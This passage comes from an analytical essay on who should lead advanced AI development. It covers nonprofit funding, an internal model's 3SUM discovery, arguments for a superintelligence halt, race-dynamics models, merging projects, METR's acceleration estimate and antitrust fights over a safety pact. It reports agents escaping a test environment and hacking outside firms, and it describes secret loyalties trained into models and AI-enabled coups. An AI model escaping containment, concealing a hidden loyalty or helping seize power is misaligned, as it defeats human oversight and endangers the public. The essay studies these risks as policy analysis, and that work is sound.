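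Companies also hire the people who could lead an independent project. In March 2026 Ai2's chief executive, Ali Farhadi, resigned to work on larger models. The chair of its board told GeekWire that it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit" and that the board had to ask whether this was the best use of donations. Microsoft soon hired Farhadi and three other senior staff, including a leader of the Olmo project, for its superintelligence team. Citing sources, GeekWire reported in *Microsoft hires former Ai2 CEO Ali Farhadi and key researchers* that Ai2's main donor was moving from general annual funding to funding individual proposals and was expected to favour practical uses of AI over building models. So a nonprofit can lose its leaders when a funder's priorities change. The three researchers among them kept their posts at the University of Washington, which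 helps them pass knowledge on to students, but they are less independent of Microsoft.

The newest kind of dependence is on models that companies have not released. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps for a list of n numbers, and for decades theorists built other results on the assumption that nobody could lower the exponent. In October 2026, Alman and Vassilevska Williams lowered the exponent to 1.9992 in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*. The new method would save only about 1% of the steps for a million numbers, but the result disproved the assumption.

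An Anthropic employee asked an internal model to check and improve some cryptographic constructions, and the model instead produced the algorithm without further human input. In September, Anthropic gave the result to Josh Alman of Columbia University and Virginia Vassilevska Williams of MIT under a confidentiality agreement. The two professors had already tried similar approaches themselves, without success. Anthropic offered to pay them and gave them access to the public version of Claude, but not to the model that had found the algorithm. They simplified and strengthened the algorithm and found new consequences. After they finished the paper, Anthropic used an internal model to verify the main results by computer.

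Other academics followed the same month with *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026). In November, *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #SAT* (2026) cited two October preprints that overturned another standard assumption, one by OpenAI and one that lists Claude as its author. It also cited a simpler version of that result by two academics. In these cases, companies' models made the discovery and academics then explained or simplified it. That role is useful, but it leaves the companies to decide which problems to work on and when to share the answers.

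### Whether openness makes AI safer

Openness lets people look for faults in a model without the developer's permission. Ai2 says that outside researchers have used its models to find unintended behaviour and gaps in medical knowledge. Researchers can do much less of this when a developer publishes only the weights. Some researchers found that reinforcement learning improved certain open-weight models at mathematics even when the rewards were wrong. One possible reason is that the developer's training data already contained the test questions, but outsiders can't check this without access to that data. Ettinger and colleagues released a version of Olmo with published, cleaned data partly so that researchers could study this problem. Such material is rare; Stanford HAI found that 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 were released without their training code.

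Openness may also keep power from becoming concentrated. Bengio accepts that limiting the most dangerous systems to a few laboratories could reduce accidents and misuse, but warns that it would give whoever controlled those laboratories too much power.

The main drawback of releasing weights is that a developer can't recall them. If someone finds a dangerous ability a month later, the developer can publish a safer version, but criminals can keep the old one. The government could keep Mythos and Fable from the public only because Anthropic still held the weights. Since a developer can always release a closed model's weights later, it makes sense to wait when the risks are unclear.

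Supporters of openness can reply that waiting achieves little if a rival will publish something similar in three months. This is a fair point about models behind the frontier. Olmo, for example, gives an attacker almost nothing new while anyone can download the much stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro. But the argument applies poorly to a leader, whose best model would by definition have abilities that nobody else had released. Three months could also be enough for hospitals and banks to repair weaknesses that the model had found.

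A nonprofit that led the race would take a larger risk by publishing its weights than any open group takes today. If it kept them secret, outsiders would have to trust it much as they now trust companies. It could compromise by publishing its test results and training methods but not its weights. The methods would still help well-funded rivals but would be of little use to a criminal without a data centre.

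### Checking the frontier without leading it

The fallback is for others to lead frontier work while these groups check, replicate and evaluate it. They are better placed for this than for leading, since academia alone produced only one of 2025's notable models. The 3SUM result shows that they can do it fast, but mathematics is an unusually easy case, because anyone with the training can check a proof without knowing how the author found it. To check a developer's claim that its model is safe, outsiders need the model itself and often much more.

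| Task | What outsiders need |
|---|---|
| Check a mathematical result | The written proof, and ideally a version that a computer can verify |
| Test for dangerous abilities | The model before release, including a version without safeguards |
| Find the cause of a behaviour | The weights, saved copies from during training, and the training data |
| Replicate a training result | The code, the data and enough compute |

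Outsiders can't afford to replicate a frontier model in full. Ai2's $152 million project averages about $30 million a year over five years, which would pay for about 11 training runs the size of Olmo 3 each year if Ai2 spent it all on training. Researchers can test some claims on small models instead. In November 2026 Ai2 released Olmicro, five models with 275 million to 2.7 billion weights, so that others could study how abilities develop as models grow. But a dangerous ability might appear only in much larger models, so small replicas can't replace access to frontier models.

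The terms of that access matter as much as the access itself. In the 3SUM case, Anthropic chose which result to share, which experts to share it with, and when. This did little harm with a theorem, but a developer could use the same control to keep safety evaluators from seeing its worst results. Evaluators would need legal protection for testing in good faith and a right to publish bad findings, with delays only for details that would help an attacker. A public body should choose the evaluators. Placing them inside companies would solve part of the problem, but it would not help the many researchers who work elsewhere.

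Their funding should last several years and not depend on the companies they assess. Nvidia's support for Ai2 is a milder conflict of interest, because Nvidia sells chips to most developers and gains when the whole industry grows. Salaries would also have to be high enough to keep some of the people companies now recruit.

Lambert argues in Interconnects that research outside the leading companies matters too, because open research trains the next generation and gives people the language they use to understand AI. Researchers who never build models might also become worse at judging other people's. That is a good reason to keep funding projects such as Olmo and Apertus, even if they never reach the frontier. But researchers who check models can't block them, so their work would protect the public only if a regulator could make companies give them access and block any model that failed.

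## The case that nobody should lead yet

Companies, governments, treaty organisations and universities would each run an AGI project differently, but none of them knows how to make superintelligence safe. Some researchers and campaigners therefore think that none of them should build it yet. Their argument has four steps:

1. No organisation has a reliable way to make a superintelligent system pursue the aims its developers intend.
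2. A superintelligent system with other aims could kill or permanently disempower everyone.
3. Anyone who led a project to build one would therefore impose a risk on billions of people who haven't accepted it. A fairer leader might share the gains better, but would still not know how to control the system.
4. So nobody should build superintelligence until certain conditions hold, such as scientific agreement that it is safe.

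The claim that nobody can yet control such a system has good support. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) plan by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, points out that developers don't write a model's goals by hand. Training sets billions of weights automatically, and nobody can work out from them how the model will act in an unfamiliar situation. Much weaker systems already misbehave. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

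The chance of a catastrophe is a matter of judgement. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of the AI researchers who answered saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Scher and colleagues consider even 10% unacceptable, because society takes strict precautions against far less likely disasters, such as accidents at nuclear plants. Someone who puts the chance at one in 10,000 could reasonably prefer to get AGI's medical benefits sooner.

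The argument also assumes that waiting would produce the missing knowledge. Some developers think researchers need powerful models to study, and may need AI to do much of the safety research. The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reply in *Against racing to AGI* that if development went twice as fast, researchers would have half as long to learn from models at each level of ability. This is a better argument for going slowly than for stopping, since a halt would give researchers no stronger models to study. Scher and colleagues defend a halt by arguing that an early AGI might itself be misaligned, so relying on it to solve alignment would be a gamble.

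### What each version would stop, and until when

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, would stop AGI as well as superintelligence. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) defines AGI as a system that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence at or above the level of the most capable people. Aguirre would allow "Tool AI", which may be very capable but does not combine all three, such as a program that can predict the shapes of proteins better than any scientist but can do nothing else.

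His plan would limit the compute developers use to train and run models, partly through controls built into the chips. Developers whose systems combined all three properties would be strictly liable for any harm, so victims would not have to prove negligence. The most dangerous systems would also need safety guarantees before anyone built them. Aguirre would lift the limits only when people had the scientific understanding and institutions to go further safely, and humanity as a whole had decided to do so. The boundary has become harder to draw since he wrote, because companies now sell general models that work as agents for hours at a time.

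The MIRI treaty is more specific. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, which is also MAGIC's starting limit, and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴, so a run of that size would be illegal. Outside monitored sites, nobody could keep a cluster larger than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip did 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would need about two years to reach the banned level:

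10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 10¹⁵) = 6.25 × 10⁷ seconds

They would pass 10²² in about a week, however, so small secret runs would still be possible.

The treaty would also restrict research into better training methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that such research cuts the operations needed to train a model of a given ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could then train it without approval. The halt might last for decades. Conditions for ending it could include a record of solving alignment problems over several years, agreement among experts on methods that would work for superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored project to continue the work.

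Tens of thousands of people signed the 2025 statement on superintelligence. As Scher and colleagues quote it, the statement calls for a ban on superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". It doesn't call for a ban on AGI, so someone could sign it and still want a company to build AGI. Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, would stop earlier, because AGI could set off an intelligence explosion.

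Other proposals have no such conditions. In September 2026 Bernie Sanders presented a bill to ban superintelligence permanently (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The same day Andrea Miotti, a co-author of MAGIC, urged governments to act before "another warning shot" (Miotti, 2026, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*).

### Whether racing pays

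A country might accept all these warnings and still race because it fears losing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing doesn't serve even the racer's own interest. They define AGI strictly, as a system at least as good as the most competent people in every area of thought. Supporters of racing expect whoever controls AGI first to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate everyone else. The table shows what a country would gain, in invented units, on the supporters' view and on Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's.

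| View | The country's choice | If its rival holds back | If its rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters of racing | Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Supporters of racing | Race | 4 | 2 |
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | Hold back | 5 | 0 |
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | Race | 3 | 1 |

The supporters think a country does better by racing, whether or not its rival races. Both countries therefore race and get a payoff of 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had held back.

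The philosophers lower the value of a two-sided race from 2 to 1 because haste makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely. Solving alignment would prevent a misaligned AI from taking over but wouldn't stop the winner from misusing AGI or the loser from starting a war to avoid defeat. They lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3 because a small lead might not bring dominance, and a rival could steal the weights or sabotage the data centres. They raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5 because cooperating countries could also reduce the remaining dangers.

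The argument depends mostly on the change from 3 to 5. Without it, a country would still have reason to race, because racing would be as good as holding back if the rival held back and better if the rival raced. The change makes holding back the better choice for a country that sufficiently trusts its rival to do the same. Taken literally, the numbers make holding back better if the chance that the rival holds back is more than one in three, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend them only as a ranking.

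Some scholars disagree that racing is destabilising. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that faster development could make relations between the powers more stable.

### Whether a race is under way

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubted in 2025 that countries were racing to AGI, because governments were investing little in frontier models, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models were open-weight. If there is no race, a country that starts one because it fears a rival may prompt another country to compete with it.

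Some of this is still true in December 2026. No government is publicly known to run a frontier project, and Moonshot AI still publishes the weights of its best model, which Beijing would probably forbid if it were seeking a decisive military lead. But the Chinese state has invested in DeepSeek, whose staff have faced travel restrictions.

American policy partly fits the philosophers' description of racing, in which a government avoids rules that would slow its own developers and tries to slow its rivals. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the Trump administration has declined to regulate AI on a large scale for fear of losing ground to China. The United States also restricts American investment in Chinese AI. But the administration took Mythos and Fable off the market in June, which would be strange if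 speed were its main aim. The evidence suggests that the two governments are rivals but not yet in an all-out race.

The companies' weakened pledges to pause suggest that they are closer to racing, but they can still stop. In September, after Florida asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, the company said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. The court case may not have caused the pause.

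### Asking to slow down and demanding a stop

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026). Willison (2026) gives a later count of 1,324. The signatories include Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They explained that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down on its own (quoted in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

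The signers want the means to slow down, but they don't ask anyone to do so yet. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they call for neither a stop nor a pause. OpenAI endorsed the letter on similar terms, saying the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

Four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, went much further on 12 November by suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want a judge to bar the companies from developing or releasing anything more capable than their best systems on the day of the filing, as EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) reports. The order would also stop AI systems from running research towards such models. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive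 Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on the executives' own warnings, such as Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI's future goes very badly. The plaintiffs argue that the companies are breaking California's law on unfair business practices and creating a public nuisance.

The suit faces serious obstacles. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* found lawyers cautious about whether anyone can sue to prevent an AI disaster before it happens. A judge would also have to decide what "more capable" means when a new model is better at some tasks and worse at others. Even a complete victory would bind only the defendants, leaving Amazon, Microsoft and every Chinese developer free to continue.

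A voluntary slowdown also has legal problems. Chatbot users have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX for publicly agreeing to "pace the frontier", which the users call an illegal restraint on competition (Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*). The companies are also defending themselves against another group that wants them to stop. A law requiring the slowdown would probably solve the competition problem.

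A slowdown and a ban differ mainly in who has to make the case. Developers can continue under a slowdown unless someone gives a good reason to intervene, whereas a ban stops them until they convince others that it is safe to continue. A slowdown would probably keep the current leaders ahead. Amodei wants a slowdown with legal waiting periods but rejects a general pause. Both policies need ways to measure AI progress and check what developers are doing, so a supporter of a ban can welcome the July letter as preparation. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, similarly welcomed calls for pacing but said the urgency required practical solutions.

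### If careful developers stop

The usual objection is that if careful developers stop, careless ones will lead. Willison notes Amodei's warning that authoritarian governments could build models more powerful than America's. This is a good argument against stopping unilaterally. Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and by December 2026 the gap was only about three months. Scher and colleagues agree that a halt has to cover every country.

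They propose making cheating difficult. Few companies make the chips needed for frontier training, so governments could track new chips from the factory and look for existing ones through sales records, electricity use and inspections. Inspectors would check what the chips were being used for. Interviews and whistleblowers could expose banned research, because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for it. The United States and China would each verify the other's compliance by its own methods.

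Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum would add sanctions severe enough to make cheating unprofitable. They are less sure about threatening to sabotage a rival's project, because the rival might respond with force and because better training methods could eventually make large data centres unnecessary.

Mutual interest should also help, since no government gains from an AI that escapes everyone's control. But leaders have to believe in the danger before it affects their decisions. Scher and colleagues admit that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt, and they suggest starting with smaller steps to build confidence.

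AI progress since then has made their plan harder to carry out. The plan mainly controls training, because they hoped to stop before anyone had trained a dangerous model. Governments that acted too late would also need more intrusive controls on running models. Anthropic has already judged Mythos too dangerous for general release, and anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro. AI also now does some research itself, as the 3SUM discovery showed, so watching human experts would no longer reveal all the banned work. The treaty could still prevent much larger training runs, but it would probably have to regulate the use of existing models as well.

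### Who would enforce a ban

Someone would have to inspect data centres, decide what counts as a violation and punish violators. The proposals differ on who should hold this power.

| Proposal | Who would enforce it | Who would decide when to end it |
|---|---|---|
| *Keep the Future Human* | National regulators, and later international bodies | Humanity as a whole, though Aguirre's summary names no body to decide for it |
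| MIRI treaty | Member governments, led by the United States and China | The same governments |
| 2025 statement | The signers name nobody | Scientists and the public, by a test the signers leave open |
| Sanders's bill | A new federal department for AI | Congress, which could repeal the ban |
| November lawsuit | A California court | The court |

Under the MIRI treaty, the United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council. Other powerful countries might join later, but Scher and colleagues would keep the council small so that it could change the rules quickly. If diplomacy and sanctions failed to stop a project, members could use other means to disrupt it. Two governments would decide how much AI the rest of the world could develop. The council might do well on the ability to pause, but it would do badly on accountability and legitimacy, because most people at risk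 would have no vote and no way to remove it.

Scher and colleagues accept that governments could misuse the power to track chips and monitor researchers. They think the present course is more dangerous, because it might leave between one and ten people in control of the first aligned superintelligence. An enforcer would have less power than those people as long as it had no superintelligence of its own, so other countries could still resist it. They would be much less able to resist if the enforcer's members secretly continued the work they had forbidden to everyone else.

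If anyone were ever to build superintelligence after a halt, someone would still have to choose a leader. MIRI's possible conditions for ending a halt include a globally monitored development project, so governments would have to settle who owned it, who ran it and who received the gains. A halt would give them more time and better evidence about safety, but the governments that had enforced it would probably have the most influence over what came next.

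## One project or several

Even after a halt, governments would have to decide how many projects to allow. MacAskill and the MAGIC proposal call for one dominant project, Bengio calls for several laboratories, and Bostrom's proposal for open global investment could involve either one company or many. Both options carry risks, because rivals push one another to move faster and a single project concentrates power.

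### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a small mathematical model of the first danger, which the journal *AI & Society* published in 2016. Several teams compete to build the first AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety:

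score = c − s

The team with the highest score wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose there are two teams and each knows the other's capability. If the leader chooses safety s, the weaker team can overtake it only by setting its own safety just below s minus the lead. The weaker team then compares two results:

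- If it overtakes, its AI succeeds with a probability of about s − lead, so its expected payoff is s − lead.
- If it lets the leader win, the leader's AI succeeds with probability s, which gives the weaker team an expected payoff of s × (1 − e).

Overtaking pays only if s − lead is greater than s × (1 − e), which simplifies to s > lead ÷ e. The leader can therefore raise its safety to that level without tempting the weaker team to overtake:

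leader's safety = lead ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2, so the probability of disaster is 0.8. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader's safety rises to 0.4 and the probability of disaster falls to 0.6. Once the lead is as large as the enmity, the leader can be completely safe. Armstrong and his co-authors give the same formula for any number of teams, where the lead is the leader's advantage over the second-best team.

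They also calculate the average risk when capabilities are random. The table applies their formulas to teams with an enmity of 1, whose capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2.

| What each team knows | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

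More teams usually mean more danger, because the best two are likely to be closer in capability. But more teams can reduce the danger when teams know only their own capability and skill matters much more than cutting corners. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors. For example, if enmity is 0.5 and capabilities range up to 5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

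A more surprising result is that teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, because a team that knows it is slightly behind can see that a small cut in safety will put it ahead. This complicates AI policy, since every developer can see from public benchmark scores how close its rivals are. But Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can make it harder for teams to build trust and reach agreements, and regulators need much of the same information.

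### What the model leaves out

Taken literally, the model predicts that two equally capable teams with any enmity between them will take no precautions. Anthropic and OpenAI are tied for first on Epoch AI's index, yet both test their models, and OpenAI said in September that it had paused training its most capable ones. Real developers have staff who may resign, customers who may leave and governments that may intervene. The model includes none of these, so the direction of the effects it predicts is more useful than the percentages.

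It also treats the race as a single choice. *To regulate or not* (2019) instead models development as a series of rounds, in which careful developers spend more and move more slowly, and the goal may take few or many rounds to reach. In that model a disaster harms the careless developer, whereas in the earlier one, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out, it harms every team equally.

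*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to AGI and finds that when the winner gains a large advantage and everyone suffers from a catastrophe, developers race however large the catastrophe would be. A developer that waits gives up the prize but would still suffer if a rival's AI went wrong.

For choosing a leader, the model's biggest omission is what the winner does with a working AI. It counts a successful project as a good result for its owner, and rivals' losses depend only on their enmity. The model would always favour merging everyone into one project, because in the model a lone team would have no reason to cut safety precautions. It doesn't account for a project that is careful with its AI and then uses it to take over a country.

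### What merging would change

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) asks whether Western countries should combine their AGI efforts. It considers the effects on racing, concentration of power and security.

A merger would remove the domestic competition that hurries American companies. The improvement might be modest, because regulation could also slow several separate companies, and teams inside one project might still compete. A merger would also remove some safety benefits of competition, since rivals examine one another's systems for faults and publish safety research to look responsible. Amodei's "Race to the Top" also depends on competition improving safety, but he concedes in his November essay that it works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

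Merging the American projects could ease or intensify the race with China. Pooling compute might increase the American lead and give the United States more time to pause later. But China might merge its own companies in response, or try to slow the American project, for example by blockading Taiwan. A merged project might also be more bureaucratic and less inventive. And if politicians had created it to beat China, they would find it harder to justify a pause at the dangerous moment, even with a larger lead.

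In the racing model, such a reaction could cancel the benefit. Suppose the United States leads China by 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, so the leader's safety is 0.4 and the risk is 0.6. If a merger doubles the lead to 0.4 but also doubles enmity to 1, safety and risk stay the same, and the merger has concentrated power without reducing the risk.

Forethought is more confident that a merger would concentrate power. The merged project would have more resources than any one company, and few outsiders would have the skill to expose its misconduct. It would also have less reason to sell its best models. Companies that compete for customers have to offer good products at low prices, which spreads the technology's benefits and gives other people some power. A president can also supervise one project much more closely than five, so the project and the government would become less independent of each other.

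Good rules could limit this concentration. A government could let many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, or forbid the project from lobbying or investing in the media. Forethought doubts that such rules would be as reliable as competition. Its reason is that a company loses customers if it stops selling good products, but a project with no rivals could have the rules changed.

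It is less clear which option is more secure. A single project has fewer systems to defend and could get more help from the government. However, it would be a more valuable target, and if it grew large enough, it might have more staff and buildings to protect than the companies it replaced. Forethought thinks that merging would protect the weights better against weaker thieves than against China, which has the skill to steal them and would have an even stronger motive. The government could also provide or require strong security at several companies without merging them.

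Forethought finds it very unclear whether merging AGI projects into one would be good or bad. Its tentative best guess is that merging would be bad because it would concentrate power. This guess depends partly on Forethought's view that the chance of a catastrophe from misalignment is below 10%, which it says is lower than many people's estimates. Someone who puts that chance at 50% could accept the whole argument about power and still prefer one project, if they thought it would be much more careful than several.

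Some people favour planning a merger now because they think one is inevitable. One argument is that training may become too expensive for more than one developer. Forethought replies that if AGI earned more than twice what it cost to train, two projects could split the revenue and both cover their costs. Another argument is that the first developer to automate AI research will leave everyone else behind. Governments could reduce that danger by requiring the leader to sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best model.

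Forethought thinks that how well either arrangement is designed matters more than the number of projects. A single project could do only the basic training and safety tests, then share models close to its best with private companies. Several projects could each be required to get a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. These two designs are fairly similar, because both put the most dangerous step under common control and leave the rest to competing companies.

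### How AI could make a coup possible

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines the worst form of concentrated power. It argues that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize control of a country. Those seizing power might be a developer's executives, military officers or an elected leader who wanted to escape legal limits. The paper identifies three things that would make this easier.

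The first is AI workers loyal to one person, such as an army of robots. A leader who had them would no longer need soldiers who might refuse an order. The second is a secret loyalty, which a developer or hacker could train into a model so that it appeared normal until they needed its help. If that model built its successors, it might also pass the loyalty on to them. The third is exclusive access to AI that is very good at hacking, planning or designing weapons. This could give a few people the equivalent of a huge expert staff while their opponents had nothing comparable.

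Having several projects helps most against exclusive access, because a rival could sell similar abilities to the courts, the opposition or other countries. It also helps to expose secret loyalties, because a developer with its own models is better able to examine a rival's and has a reason to publish what it finds. An army that bought from several developers would be harder to subvert through one of them.

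Competition does much less to stop an elected leader who already commands the army and can order every supplier to cooperate. More projects also mean more executives who might attempt a coup, although each would have a smaller chance of success. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore also recommend measures that are useful with any number of projects, such as training AI to refuse to help with a coup and checking models for hidden loyalties.

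Having several projects protects against a coup only while their abilities are fairly similar. If one developer used AI to improve its models much faster than the others could, it might gain exclusive access to the most advanced AI even if no government merged the projects.

### Whether the leader is pulling away

The best evidence about such an acceleration comes from Anthropic, where a small team spent eleven weeks preparing METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test results, staff and compute, but that Anthropic redacted much of the evidence before publication.

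METR estimated that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Different ways of analysing the data gave between 1.1 and 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and saw no obvious obstacle to more of it over the next year.

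A steady doubling would give Anthropic two years of progress in one. Progress could be faster still if each improvement speeds up the next. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that a naive projection of compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year. The measurement can't show whether the acceleration will compound. It also covers mostly tasks with clear answers, and AI may improve faster at these than at the judgement researchers need to choose good experiments.

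Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which applies when the company observes or expects progress at twice the old rate, plausibly because of AI. Separately, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the main threshold, citing what it expected of future models.

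METR's main estimate compares Anthropic with its own past, so none of this proves that the company is pulling ahead of its rivals. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration was only 1.4 times. The other developers may have sped up less, but Bot Mutiny reports two other explanations from METR: Anthropic's earlier progress may have looked slower than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

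Public models show little sign that any developer is far ahead. Anthropic and OpenAI are level on one index. On another, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind in December. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged by about three months on average. The two estimates use different tests, but the lag doesn't seem to have changed much.

A lead that stays constant in time can still grow in capability. If the frontier is moving 1.4 to 1.9 times as fast as before, 93 days now contain as much progress as roughly 130 to 177 days did at the old rate. In the racing model, a lead is a difference in capability, so by that measure the leaders' advantage over open-weight developers has grown even though the gap in time hasn't. The gap in time is also about twice as long in cybersecurity, where a lead could matter a great deal in a conflict.

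If Anthropic's best internal model is months ahead of its public one, its lead may be larger than it appears, but OpenAI and Google may have made similar progress that they haven't released. So far the evidence fits a fast race between a few companies better than a race that one company has won. Domestic competition therefore still puts pressure on the leaders, and a merger would remove a check on whoever ran the merged project.

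### Several developers that coordinate

Companies could stay separate and try to agree not to rush. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could agree to be safer than competition alone would allow, especially where the race is most dangerous. This would reduce the pressure to rush without putting every model under one owner.

On 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed a three-step plan. First, each company would let outside evaluators work inside it and check that it kept its commitments. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Amodei thought that even an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, because researchers can now learn a lot about misalignment from existing models.

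Amodei recognised that the second step could be illegal, because American antitrust law restricts what competitors may agree on. He asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety talks. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX's AI division, SpaceXAI, supported his call the same day. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman also promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

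Four people who pay for chatbots sued the companies on 18 September, seeking an injunction and triple damages. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that they rely on section 1 of the Sherman Act, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The plaintiffs describe the deal as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", and their complaint contains no leaked emails or secret witnesses. They even cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk.

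The plaintiffs argue that slower progress makes a subscription less valuable, and they object to rivals agreeing to offer less than competition would produce. They don't object to one company slowing down by itself (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026) or to companies asking the government for rules (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026).

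An older case helps the plaintiffs. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers whose code of ethics barred them from bidding against one another on price. The engineers said that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court held that they could not defend the rule by arguing that competition itself was harmful. AI companies could reply that a shared safety test makes their products better, as industrial safety standards do. That defence is stronger for an agreement about how to test a model than for one about how fast to improve it.

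Regulators have been suspicious of AI companies' request for an antitrust exemption. In September Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, questioned the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and an exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The companies approached both Congress and federal regulators, and the Trump administration later dismissed their efforts as "moat-digging", meaning that they wanted to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Some senators were more sympathetic and tried to add an exemption to a defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

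In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked independent antitrust specialists how the law should treat companies that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities for safety reasons. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The lawyer Evan Miller similarly argues in Law360's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law already leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

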